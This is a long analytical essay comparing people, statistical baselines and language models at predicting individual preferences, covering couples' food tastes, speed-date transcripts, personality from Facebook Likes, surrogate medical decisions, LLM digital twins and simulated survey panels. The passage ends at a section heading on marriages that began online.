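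The average covers two age groups that performed differently. Young couples, who had been together for about two years, were right 42.2% of the time, slightly more than the 40.6% they would have got by giving the most common answer among young people. Older couples were right 36.5% of the time, less than the 44.1% they would have got by giving the most common answer among older people. They often wrongly predicted that their partner shared their taste.

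The bottom row of the table shows that people repeated only 53.1% of their own answers, so no predictor could have come near 100%. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is somewhat above 53.1% because always predicting a person's most common answer is right more often than two of their answers agree. For example, if a man rates a dish 3 on 70% of days and 2 on the rest, two of his ratings agree 58% of the time, but always predicting 3 is right 70% of the time.

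These results don't show that spouses know nothing about each other's tastes. The researchers deliberately chose unusual items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that nobody could rely on a memory of their partner eating that dish. This is a sensible way to test whether people can generalise from what they know, but it removed most of a spouse's advantage over an algorithm, which is remembering how their partner reacted to the same dish before.

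Couples predict each other's choices of ordinary food better than they would by always guessing yes. Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, asked 199 newlywed couples which of 12 restaurant dishes they would order and which their partner would. The newlyweds correctly predicted 78% of the dishes their partner would order and 62% of those their partner wouldn't. Participants would order 66% of the dishes, so these figures imply that about 73% of predictions were right, compared with 66% for always guessing yes.

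Pollmann and Scheibehenne explain why the raw percentages mislead. If Ann likes 90 dishes out of 100 and Betty, who has no idea which, picks 60 at random as Ann's likes, Betty will on average identify 54 of the 90 likes and 4 of the 10 dislikes. She gets more of the likes right (60%) than the dislikes (40%) only because she guessed "like" more often. The researchers therefore divided each person's correct predictions by the number that guessing at the same rate would produce. Betty would score 1 on both. The newlyweds averaged 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes, so they did have particular knowledge of each other, mostly about their dislikes, which were less common than their likes.

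This suggests that a spouse is worth asking about the ways a man's tastes differ from most people's. A popularity list correctly predicts the many dishes he likes along with everyone else, but it can't identify the popular dish he can't stand.

It is less clear whether forty more years of marriage help. In *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2019) tested predictions about 18 familiar foods among 2,854 people from a representative German survey. Predictions were off by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. Longer relationships went with slightly better predictions, by about 0.15 points for 30 extra years together. This contradicts the earlier study, which had only 20 older couples. Strong and widely shared tastes were the easiest to predict, and partners with similar tastes predicted each other better.

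### Strangers, friends and films

Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues (2008) compared people's predictions with an algorithm's when both had the same information about a stranger. They gave active members of MovieLens, a film-rating site, part of the stranger's ratings and asked them to predict some of the stranger's other ratings. The algorithm used collaborative filtering, which predicts someone's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. It was more accurate on average, though some members beat it.

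Sharma and Cosley (2014), in *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing*, point out the odd result that people's predictions got worse as the stranger's profile became more like their own. Perhaps members who recognised their own taste assumed the stranger agreed with them about everything else, as the older couples did. Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths (2020), in *Recommendation as Generalization*, note another result, that strangers could outperform the algorithm on unusual profiles. This makes sense, because the algorithm relies on finding similar people and an unusual person has few of them.

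The same tendency appears when friends recommend films. Sharma and Cosley showed 87 pairs of Facebook friends a shared list of up to 20 films, which a simple algorithm had picked from the Likes of each person's friends. Participants could rate the films and recommend them to their partner. They said they tailored their recommendations to the other person, but they mostly passed on films they liked themselves, and they rated those films higher than the recipients did. Recipients gave the recommended films an average of about 3.9 out of 5, barely above the 3.85 average for all films. Friends had less room to help, though, because the algorithm had already removed the films that neither person was likely to enjoy.

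People predict their own taste much better than other people's. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a MovieLens feature that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member later watched and rated the film. The study used these cases to compare the members' forecasts with the site's own predictions and with recommenders trained for the study on up to 33 million ratings.

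| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Right order for two films rated by the same member |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens' own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |

Adding the member's forecast to all the machine predictions raised the variance explained from 34% to 51%. To check whether members later gave whatever rating they had predicted, Chen and colleagues used films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. The forecasts still correlated 0.67 with the old ratings, but on those older, heavily rated films the machine predictions were at least as accurate as the members' forecasts.

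The trained recommenders' results also show how easily a comparison can be unfair to an algorithm. When the researchers used monthly copies of the ratings, which lacked members' most recent ratings, the members' lead over the recommenders in ordering films was exaggerated. In the corrected comparison, that lead was no longer distinguishable from chance. The researchers recommend giving the algorithm all the data the platform has at the time of the forecast.

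These members were far better forecasters than the women in Daniel Gilbert's speed-dating experiment, who predicted their enjoyment less accurately from a man's profile than from another woman's report. Practice is one likely reason, since someone who has rated hundreds of films has made a forecast and learned the result hundreds of times. A trailer is also a sample of the film, whereas a dating profile isn't a sample of an evening with the man. If this is right, customers' own forecasts are a weak benchmark for a dating algorithm, and beating them is little evidence that the algorithm is accurate.

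The members in Krishnan's study and in Chen's had similar experience with films and the rating scale, but Krishnan's predicted less accurately than an algorithm and Chen's predicted more accurately. The difference was that Krishnan's members were predicting strangers' tastes, while Chen's were predicting their own. So outperforming strangers, or even friends, is not evidence that an algorithm can predict people's preferences better than they can themselves.

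### Reading a date

It is harder to compare algorithms with people at judging dates, because a judge has to see something of the couple. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) used recordings of the 2007 speed dates at Northwestern, from which Joel and colleagues had earlier tried to predict desire using questionnaires. They gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 four-minute dates, about 860 words each, and asked how likely the two people were to say yes to each other and exchange contact details. Four people read 500 of the same transcripts, and eighteen others watched the videos. All of them gave ratings from 1 to 9.

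The table also includes, as a predictor, the number of words in the transcript, which Matz and colleagues list among the features they measured. In the last column, I converted each correlation into the chance of ranking a date that ended in a match above one that didn't, assuming the ratings follow bell curves.

| Judge | Correlation with an actual match | Match ranked above non-match |
|---|---|---|
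| GPT-4, from the transcript | 0.12 | 58 times in 100 |
| People, from the transcript | 0.13 | 59 times in 100 |
| Number of words in the transcript | 0.13 | 59 times in 100 |
| People, from the video | 0.31 | 71 times in 100 |

Matz and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 predicted matches as well as people who had the same information. But counting the words in the conversation predicted them as well as either did, presumably because couples who got on talked more.

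The sample was also too small to show that GPT-4 and the readers were equally good. With 500 dates, the readers' true correlation could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.22.

The comparison between the readers and the video viewers was uneven because there were more viewers. The viewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.92, and the readers' only 0.46. If those figures refer to averaged ratings, a standard formula predicts that using twelve readers instead of four would have raised their reliability to 0.72 and their correlation with matching from 0.13 to about 0.16. With an unlimited number of readers, the correlation would have reached 0.19. So most of the viewers' advantage came from what they could see and hear. Some of that was probably the daters' looks, in which case the viewers were partly predicting who is popular rather than who suits whom.

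Matz and colleagues claim that GPT-4's ratings added information to the daters' own predictions. Right after each date, the daters had rated how likely they were to say yes. When the researchers combined those ratings with GPT-4's, GPT-4's still helped to predict a match (coefficient 0.19, standard error 0.09). The transcript readers' ratings didn't (0.03, standard error 0.16). The researchers infer that GPT-4 used cues that both the daters and the readers had missed.

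That overstates the results. The two coefficients differ by 0.16, with an uncertainty of about 0.18, so the readers' ratings may have added as much as GPT-4's. GPT-4's effect is also small. If the ratings were standardised, a date that GPT-4 rated one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 times the odds of a match, which would raise a 23% chance to about 27%. The video viewers' ratings had a coefficient more than twice as large (0.46). For at least some outcomes, GPT-4's contribution was no longer statistically significant once the equation included both human groups' ratings.

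Whether people or GPT-4 predict better also depends on the outcome. For the daters' ratings of the date, the transcript readers' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.46 for the video viewers and between 0.13 and 0.23 for GPT-4. People who read a transcript were clearly better than GPT-4 at predicting these ratings, but no better at predicting whether the daters would exchange contact details.

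GPT-4 scored low partly because it relied on the wrong cues. It gave higher ratings to conversations with a positive tone (a correlation of 0.28), but tone was almost unrelated to matching (0.05). It gave lower ratings to conversations with words such as "not" and "never", though these were slightly more likely to lead to a match. It also overlooked talk about money, which was one of the better signs that two people would not match. The human judges made many of the same mistakes, and GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with theirs than with what the daters reported.

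The researchers also had GPT-4 rate each date on 13 features that it had named itself, such as humour, flirtation and shared interests. Together, these ratings explained about twice as much of the variance in matching as GPT-4's direct prediction did, which would be a correlation of roughly 0.17. But the researchers apparently did not test the combined ratings on held-out dates, so part of the gain may be overfitting.

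This study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and models have improved a lot since. Matz and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus, whose ratings correlated 0.71 with GPT-4's and gave similar results. Later work has mostly asked different questions. Shang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues had newer models simulate dates, which tests a forecast made before two people meet. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 language models rate invented profiles, and 198 people put the profiles in a similar order. The models and the people therefore share ideas about who sounds likeable, but the transcripts of the Northwestern dates show that people and a model can share an idea that is wrong.

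*Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) comes closer to the experiment needed, although it studies conversations between people and robots. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated rapport on the same scale as human annotators. Each model received the transcript alone, the transcript and sound, or the transcript, sound and video, depending on what it could process. Running current models on the Northwestern recordings in the same way would show whether they can match the video viewers' 0.31, and whether they beat the word count.

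Even a high score would be of limited use to a matchmaker, because every judge in this contest saw the date itself.

### Friends, spouses and personality

The best-known study in which an algorithm beat friends and spouses tested judgments of personality, not preferences. *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's scores from the pages they had Liked. They also asked Facebook friends of some participants to rate those participants' personalities on a ten-item questionnaire.

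The model's predictions correlated 0.56 with people's own scores, and the friends' descriptions correlated 0.49. At those correlations, the model could pick the more outgoing of two people about 69 times in 100, and a friend could do so about 66 times. With 10 Likes the model beat a work colleague, with 70 a friend or flatmate, with 150 a family member and with 300 a spouse. The average participant had 227 Likes, so a typical spouse was slightly more accurate than the model.

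Two features of the design favoured the model. The first is that the friends' questionnaire had only two questions for each of the five traits. A short questionnaire gives a noisy score however well the friend knows the person. If a friend's judgement, measured perfectly, would correlate 0.60 with the person's own scores, a short form with a reliability of 0.67 would lower the observed correlation to 0.60 × √0.67, or 0.49. Researchers can correct for unreliability statistically, but the correction relies on an estimate, and the model's lead over the friends was only 0.07. Asking the friends all 100 questions would have been a better test.

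Second, the person supplied both the Likes and the outcome the model had to predict. A man who wants to seem adventurous can Like pages about skydiving and then describe himself as adventurous, even if his friends know that he avoids risk. The model would predict his answers correctly, and his friends' accurate judgments would count as errors. The researchers had also trained the model, but not the friends, on thousands of other people's answers to the same questionnaire, so the model could learn how people with certain Likes tend to answer it, including their habits of answering.

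Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the judgements against things other than the questionnaire, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's personality scores predicted most of these better than the friends' did. This is stronger evidence than the 0.56 correlation, because friends' judgements can't score worse on these measures merely because they disagree with someone's self-image. It still doesn't separate knowledge of personality from everything else that Likes reveal. Someone's Liked pages may directly reveal their politics, and a personality score calculated from those pages can carry that information.

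Even an accurate personality score wouldn't help much in choosing a partner for Ruth, because the questionnaires at Northwestern measured personality and still couldn't predict compatibility.

### Surrogates and medical choices

When a patient can't make a medical decision, doctors usually ask a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient appointed earlier, what the patient would have wanted. This is similar to predicting a partner's taste in food, but a mistake may lead to the patient's death or keep them alive against their wishes.

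Researchers test surrogates by asking patients who can still answer what they would choose in hypothetical situations, such as needing a ventilator after a severe stroke, and separately asking the surrogates to predict those choices. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006) combined 16 such studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

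Whether 68% accuracy is good for a surrogate depends on the base rate. If 80% of patients would refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal is 12 points more accurate than the surrogate.

William Smucker, Renate Houts and colleagues (2000) tested that baseline in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do*. This was the medical version of the test with couples and kitchen designs. The surrogates patients had chosen to decide for them predicted their choices no better than the most common answers among other patients did.

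Relatives can make the same mistake as couples and assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves. They also have to imagine a situation the patient has never been in, so they have no earlier choice to go on. And they seldom find out whether they were right, because a patient who can't speak rarely recovers to tell them.

These results led Annette Rid and Wendler (2014) to propose a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use a large survey of people's preferences to estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mechanical prediction was typically at least as accurate as clinicians' judgement, so the idea that a formula might do as well as a person isn't new. Critics object that patients may not want decisions made for them on the basis of what similar people usually want.

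Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative to meet that objection. They would train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions, then use it to predict what the patient would choose. They argued that this was feasible with current technology. They didn't test such a model, so their article doesn't show that it would predict the patient's choices better than a relative would.

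The evidence on couples suggests how to run that trial. Patients who can still answer would state their wishes, and the language model, a relative and the table of common answers would all predict them. The table matters most because a model could match the relatives' 68% by learning which treatments most people refuse, without using the patient's emails. Its makers could detect this by giving it another patient's emails and checking whether its accuracy fell. Asking the patients the same questions again some weeks later would show how much of the remaining error was the predictors' fault, since people who change their minds about food may also change their minds about a ventilator.

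## Accuracy about a person and accuracy about a crowd

Earp and colleagues proposed a language model that would answer for one patient. Companies already sell models that answer for shoppers, voters and survey respondents, so a shampoo maker can ask a thousand simulated customers about a new product in an afternoon. One such company, Simile, whose method comes from a Stanford study, raised $100 million from investors in February 2026, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

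A simulation can predict a crowd's preferences accurately and still be useless for predicting those of each person in it. That is enough for the shampoo maker, who wants to know what share of customers would buy the shampoo, whether or not the simulated Ruth agrees with the real one. A dating site has to know what Ruth in particular will like.

### Making a simulated person

The simplest kind of simulation needs only a few demographic facts. A developer tells the model to answer as, say, a 52-year-old college-educated woman in Ohio who votes Republican, then gives it a survey question. Thousands of real women fit that description, so the model is simulating a type of person.

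A digital twin simulates one real person. To make one, researchers collect a lot of information from that person, paste it into the model's prompt and add a new question. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study led from Columbia University, Peng, Gui and colleagues gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The Stanford researchers used the transcript of a two-hour interview, about 6,500 words. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on many people's answers.

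Kinzinger and Hartmann found that when the prompt included everything they had on a person, all three of their models were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary.

### The noise ceiling and normalised accuracy

Researchers usually score a twin by how often it gives the same answer as the person it models. Some give partial credit on numerical scales. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 5/6, or 0.83.

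People don't always give the same answer twice, though. Suppose researchers ask a thousand people a set of questions, ask them again two weeks later, and find that they repeat 80% of their answers. A model that matches 68% of the answers then has a normalised accuracy of 68/80, or 0.85. Its makers could say it is 85% as accurate as people are about themselves.

A rule that treats everyone alike can beat that score. If 70% of people give the most common answer to each question, always guessing that answer scores 70/80, or 0.875. The model's score therefore doesn't show that it has learned most of what there is to know about each person.

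Normalised accuracy is misleading here because it measures from zero, while a rule that uses no personal information is already 70% accurate. A more informative score is how much of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency the model closes. The gap is 10 points and the model is 2 points below the baseline, so it scores −20%.

The real noise ceiling is also higher than 80%, for the same reason as with the couples who rated dishes twice. If everyone has an 89% chance of giving their usual answer to a yes-or-no question, the same person's answers on two occasions agree 80% of the time. But a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 89% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11. So a model that scores 1 may still have room to improve.

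### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues built the best-known set of digital twins in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, along with a personality test, economic games and several experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

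The study became famous for its 2024 result, a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on the General Social Survey, which Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported. In November 2026 the researchers published a revised version with the raw figures below, from which I calculated the last column.

| What the model had | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
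|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The person's survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| The person's interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Simulations based on interviews were 9 points more accurate than those based on demographic facts, which closed nearly half of the 19-point gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency. Simulations based on surveys did about as well as those based on interviews, so a company that already has a customer's survey answers may not need the two-hour interview.

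The demographic simulation may be too weak a baseline, because it is a language model's guess. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic facts. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table and the best language model were each right 58.9% of the time, and a logistic regression on the same facts was right 62.2% of the time. On questions about values from 63 countries, the table scored 38.8% and the best model 27.7%. If a table would also beat the demographic simulation on Park's questions, the interviews added less than 9 points of accuracy to what a statistician could have achieved without them.

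Peng and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. A woman who tells the interviewer that she goes to church every Sunday has already answered a later question about religious attendance. A model that finds this in the transcript can fill in the answer for her, but it hasn't predicted a preference she left unstated.

The games are a harder test, because participants could earn up to $10 more depending on their choices. Neither surveys nor interviews improved the twins' predictions of these choices, though the twins did get better at predicting what people say about themselves. A vendor who promises to predict spending needs to predict what people do when money is involved.

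### The Columbia twins

A group including Olivier Toubia at Columbia built a public set of digital twins from 2,058 Americans. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that when people repeated 17 tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones with an accuracy of 81.7%. The twins reached about 72%, a normalised accuracy of 0.88 (72% divided by 81.7%). Peng and colleagues point out that this first test did not compare the twins with simulations given only demographic facts.

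Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. They registered 164 outcomes in advance. For each outcome they measured accuracy, with partial credit, and the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

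| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Higher of two people picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56 times in 100 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55 times in 100 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53 times in 100 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50 times in 100 |

Using five hundred answers raised accuracy by 0.002 compared with using 14 demographic facts, which could easily be chance. Even random answers scored 0.629, because the scoring gives generous partial credit. If people's answers were spread evenly over a seven-point scale, always guessing 4 would score 0.71.

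The correlation was more sensitive to personal information, but it was still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Some of it reflects differences between versions of a question rather than between individuals. A model with no personal information reached 0.080 because participants in some studies saw different versions, and the model's answers changed with the version.

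Accuracy and correlation can change independently. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar age and background who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both, while the twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. On the real question behind this example, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy barely moved, from 0.892 to 0.907. A company looking for the most anxious tenth of its customers would much prefer the twins, but it could not see their advantage from a headline accuracy figure.

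#### Two correlations with the same name

Park's team at Stanford had reported a much higher correlation than Columbia's 0.197, but it had calculated a different kind of correlation, across questions for one person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two kinds separately, and the difference is easy to see with made-up numbers.

Suppose Ruth answers four questions with 7, 5, 2 and 3, and the average answers are 6, 5, 3 and 2. A model that gives everyone the average answers has a correlation of 0.91 with Ruth across the four questions. It would do about as well for most other people. But on any single question it gives everyone the same number, so it can't rank people, and researchers count its correlation across people as 0.

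Like a joke's popularity or a man's partner effect, the average answer can make a prediction about Ruth accurate without any information specific to her. Subtracting it first, as the corrected pattern metric does for partner ideals, would leave only the accuracy that comes from information about Ruth herself.

#### Where twins fail

The Columbia twins tracked their human counterparts' answers better on questions about cognitive skills, personality, social conflict and dealings with technology. They did worse on politics, ratings of whether something is good or bad, and questions where one answer makes a person look better than another, where they tended to give the more respectable answer. They also reported less use of Netflix and TikTok, and less concern about online tracking, than their counterparts did.

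The twins also showed too much knowledge, tending to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer. They failed to reproduce some well-known irrational habits in how people choose between products. A preselected option swayed them in a classic experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. This is another form of leakage, and it will make a twin tested only on famous experiments look more human than it is.

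Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for political moderates. So a firm that tests a product on twins would get less accurate results for poorer customers.

### Richer data in Germany

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They built twins of 500 people from basic facts and up to 728 answers each, then tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation across people was 0.59, enough to identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 70% of the time. One of the models was 65% to 66% accurate with no information about the person.

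They also increased the amount of personal information in steps. From the basic facts to the full set, accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points and the correlation rose by about 0.22. Most of the improvement came in the middle steps, and the last quarter of the questions added little.

These figures are three times as high as Columbia's correlation partly because the questions were different. Only seven of the test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values and personality. The rest covered topics such as migration, housing, work and income. The test questions were also drawn at random from the same survey year as the questions used to build the twins, and a person's rent is easier to predict if you know their job and their flat. The Columbia twins had to predict how the people they modelled would react to things those people had never seen before, which is closer to predicting preferences.

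*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a better design for testing claims about the future. It builds simulations of 6,276 Dutch panel members from their earlier answers and scores them against the same people's 2023 answers.

### Averages without individuals

A simulation can get an average right with no information about who is above it. If the twins' survey answers were shuffled among the participants, so that Ruth got Carl's and Carl got Olga's, the average and spread would stay the same, but the answers assigned to each participant would no longer be based on that participant.

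Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured how close the Columbia twins come to this. They reconstructed 12 experiments in which people saw one of two versions of a problem. The effect is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, in standard deviations. They calculated the correlation among people who saw the same version, so a model's response to the change in wording can't raise it.

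| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (one choice worded in two ways) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring (a number shown before an estimate) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Proportion dominance (a high share against a high number) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

In the framing experiment, the twins did well on the average effect but gave no information about which people answered above or below the average for their version. In the proportion dominance experiment, they had the highest correlation of the 12 experiments but an average effect in the wrong direction. The twins' effects had the same direction as people's in seven experiments, though some of those effects were several times too large or too small. The median correlation was 0.028.

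Wang and colleagues translate this into how many real participants a researcher could replace. Predictions with a correlation of $r$ remove at most a share $r^2$ of the variance of an estimated average. To replace one participant in ten, a researcher needs $r^2$ above 0.1, or a correlation of about 0.32. The best twins reached 0.26, so even an unlimited number of them could not make up for a study 10% short of its planned size.

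The twins' 500 answers may have had too little to do with these experiments, so Wang and colleagues tried questions about how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4, the best of six models, reached a mean correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's average error on the group results was nearly twice as large (44.8 points against 23.3), so the newer model had improved much more at predicting the group than at predicting individuals.

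### Too alike and too different

Simulated people vary less than real ones. In the Columbia studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were copying.

Language models also exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the differences in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to 67% of the differences among simulated Americans. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), describes simulated responses that exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

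Both errors can occur together. Suppose liberals rate a policy 4.25 on average and conservatives 3.75, with a standard deviation of 1.5 inside each group. Politics then explains about 3% of the variation, because the two groups mostly overlap. Now suppose every simulated liberal answers 5 and every simulated conservative answers 3. The overall standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1, so the simulated answers vary too little. But the gap between the groups is four times too large, and politics explains all of the variation.

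Errors in the simulations can cost a company money even if it only cares about groups. Chen and colleagues asked which demographic group a marketing team would target if it trusted the simulations. The models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and would have led the team to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. The larger models exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest one.

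More personal information doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès of twins made from up to 500 of each person's answers. A few facts about the person predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's own. The article suggests that developers first estimate the typical answer for people with a given profile, then separately add a realistic amount of individual variation. That would make the crowd look right, but it wouldn't make the simulated Ruth any more like Ruth unless the variation came from something true about her.

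### Simulated shoppers

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs had language models play shoppers and say in their own words whether they would buy a product. Software then converted each reply into a rating by comparing it with sample statements for each point on a rating scale. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the test used 57 surveys of ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents. The simulated shoppers reached about 90% of human survey reliability.

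The 90% is a normalised score, so the questions about ceilings and baselines apply to it. It concerns the average rating of each product, not whether a particular shopper would buy. The ceiling is roughly how well one human panel's averages agree with another's. When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, instead of written answers that were then converted to ratings, its correlation with the human averages was 0.72 and its normalised score was 89.6%, which implies a ceiling of about 0.80. At those correlations, the model would rank two products in the same order as the human panel 76 times in 100, and a second human panel would do so about 80 times.

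This is a good result for choosing which of 57 ideas to drop, if nothing simpler does as well. The useful comparisons would be with a product manager's ranking and with a regression on the ratings of earlier products with a similar price and purpose.

The direct ratings showed the same pattern as the Columbia twins. They put the products in nearly the right order, but their distribution matched people's poorly, with a similarity of 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical. A company that used them to estimate how many people would *definitely* buy a product could be badly wrong. Converting written replies into ratings was meant to fix this mismatch.

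The outcome was also a stated preference, since respondents rated how likely they were to buy something they couldn't yet buy. Popular AI points out that 90% reliability does not mean 90% accuracy in predicting purchases. If people overstate how often they'd buy an expensive toothpaste, a perfect simulation of their survey answers overstates it too.

Reliability can also mislead because a simulation may agree well with itself. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarises a test by Steffen Jahn and colleagues. They ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with 21 simulated samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three human samples. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results very well without reproducing people's results equally well.

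Some vendors address this by interviewing real customers first. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tested this approach on reactions to mailers, commercials and advertising claims. Digital twins given interview transcripts generally predicted better than twins given demographic facts. But interviews run by an AI moderator had no detectable advantage over fixed-script interviews in predicting ratings or rankings.

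### The case for simulated crowds

Defenders of the method can accept nearly all of this. A company that will print one slogan for everybody needs to know which slogan people like best on average, not a correlation across individuals. Comparing options is also easier than estimating their ratings, because simulated shoppers who rate every product half a point too high still put the products in the right order.

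The averages still need to be accurate, and in the Columbia studies they often weren't. The twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying roughly ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same bias.

A small human sample can correct a shared bias. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used most of a fixed number of human answers to measure and subtract the model's errors. This brought the bias below 5% and raised the effective sample size by up to 14%, so 1,000 real answers were as informative as up to 1,140. Wang and colleagues were less successful at reducing the number of human participants needed, but they also found that real answers removed much of the error in averages. With 500 real answers, GPT-5.4's error on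 the questions about political parties fell from 26 points to 4.

Better methods may help as well. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that most studies have used only a small fraction of the available techniques, which include asking the model to predict as an expert would instead of playing a character. Chen and colleagues' results support this approach. When they asked models what percentage of a group would give each answer, the distributions came much closer to the human ones than when the models answered as one person at a time. A company interested only in the crowd may not need to simulate individuals.

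It is harder to say whether stronger models will predict individuals well. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.232. Models have improved a lot since. But part of the problem is missing information, and a more intelligent model can't infer a taste that nothing in Ruth's 500 answers reflects.

In Park's revised results, the most accurate simulation was an open model fine-tuned on other participants' answers, including their answers to the test questions. It beat a frontier model that had each person's interview and survey. Apparently it helped to know how other people with similar histories had answered the same question, which is also how the joke recommender worked. A company with a new shampoo has no such answers until it asks some real people.

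## Selection: who ends up in the data

When a company asks real people, the answers depend on which people it reaches. Suppose 5% of couples break up when both partners are steady, and 20% of all other couples do. On one dating site, 80% of the couples are steady, so 8% break up. Among couples who met elsewhere, half are steady and 12.5% break up. The site could truthfully advertise that its couples are 36% less likely to split up, although the whole difference comes from its larger share of steady couples.

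A dating site's couples may break up less often than other couples even if its algorithm does nothing. Suppose 89% of the site's members are steady, compared with 71% of other people, and a couple is steady only when both partners are. Random pairing would then make about 80% of the site's couples steady, compared with about half of other couples. The difference in break-ups would be a selection effect, meaning it comes from who got into the data.

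Researchers try to remove selection effects by comparing similar people, but they can only account for traits they have measured. Suppose nobody has measured steadiness, and 60% of steady couples are graduates, compared with 40% of other couples. Among graduates, 7% of the site's couples would break up, compared with 11% of couples who met elsewhere. Among non-graduates, the figures would be 9% and 14%. Education is related to steadiness, but adjusting for it hardly changes the site's advantage.

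### Marriages that began online

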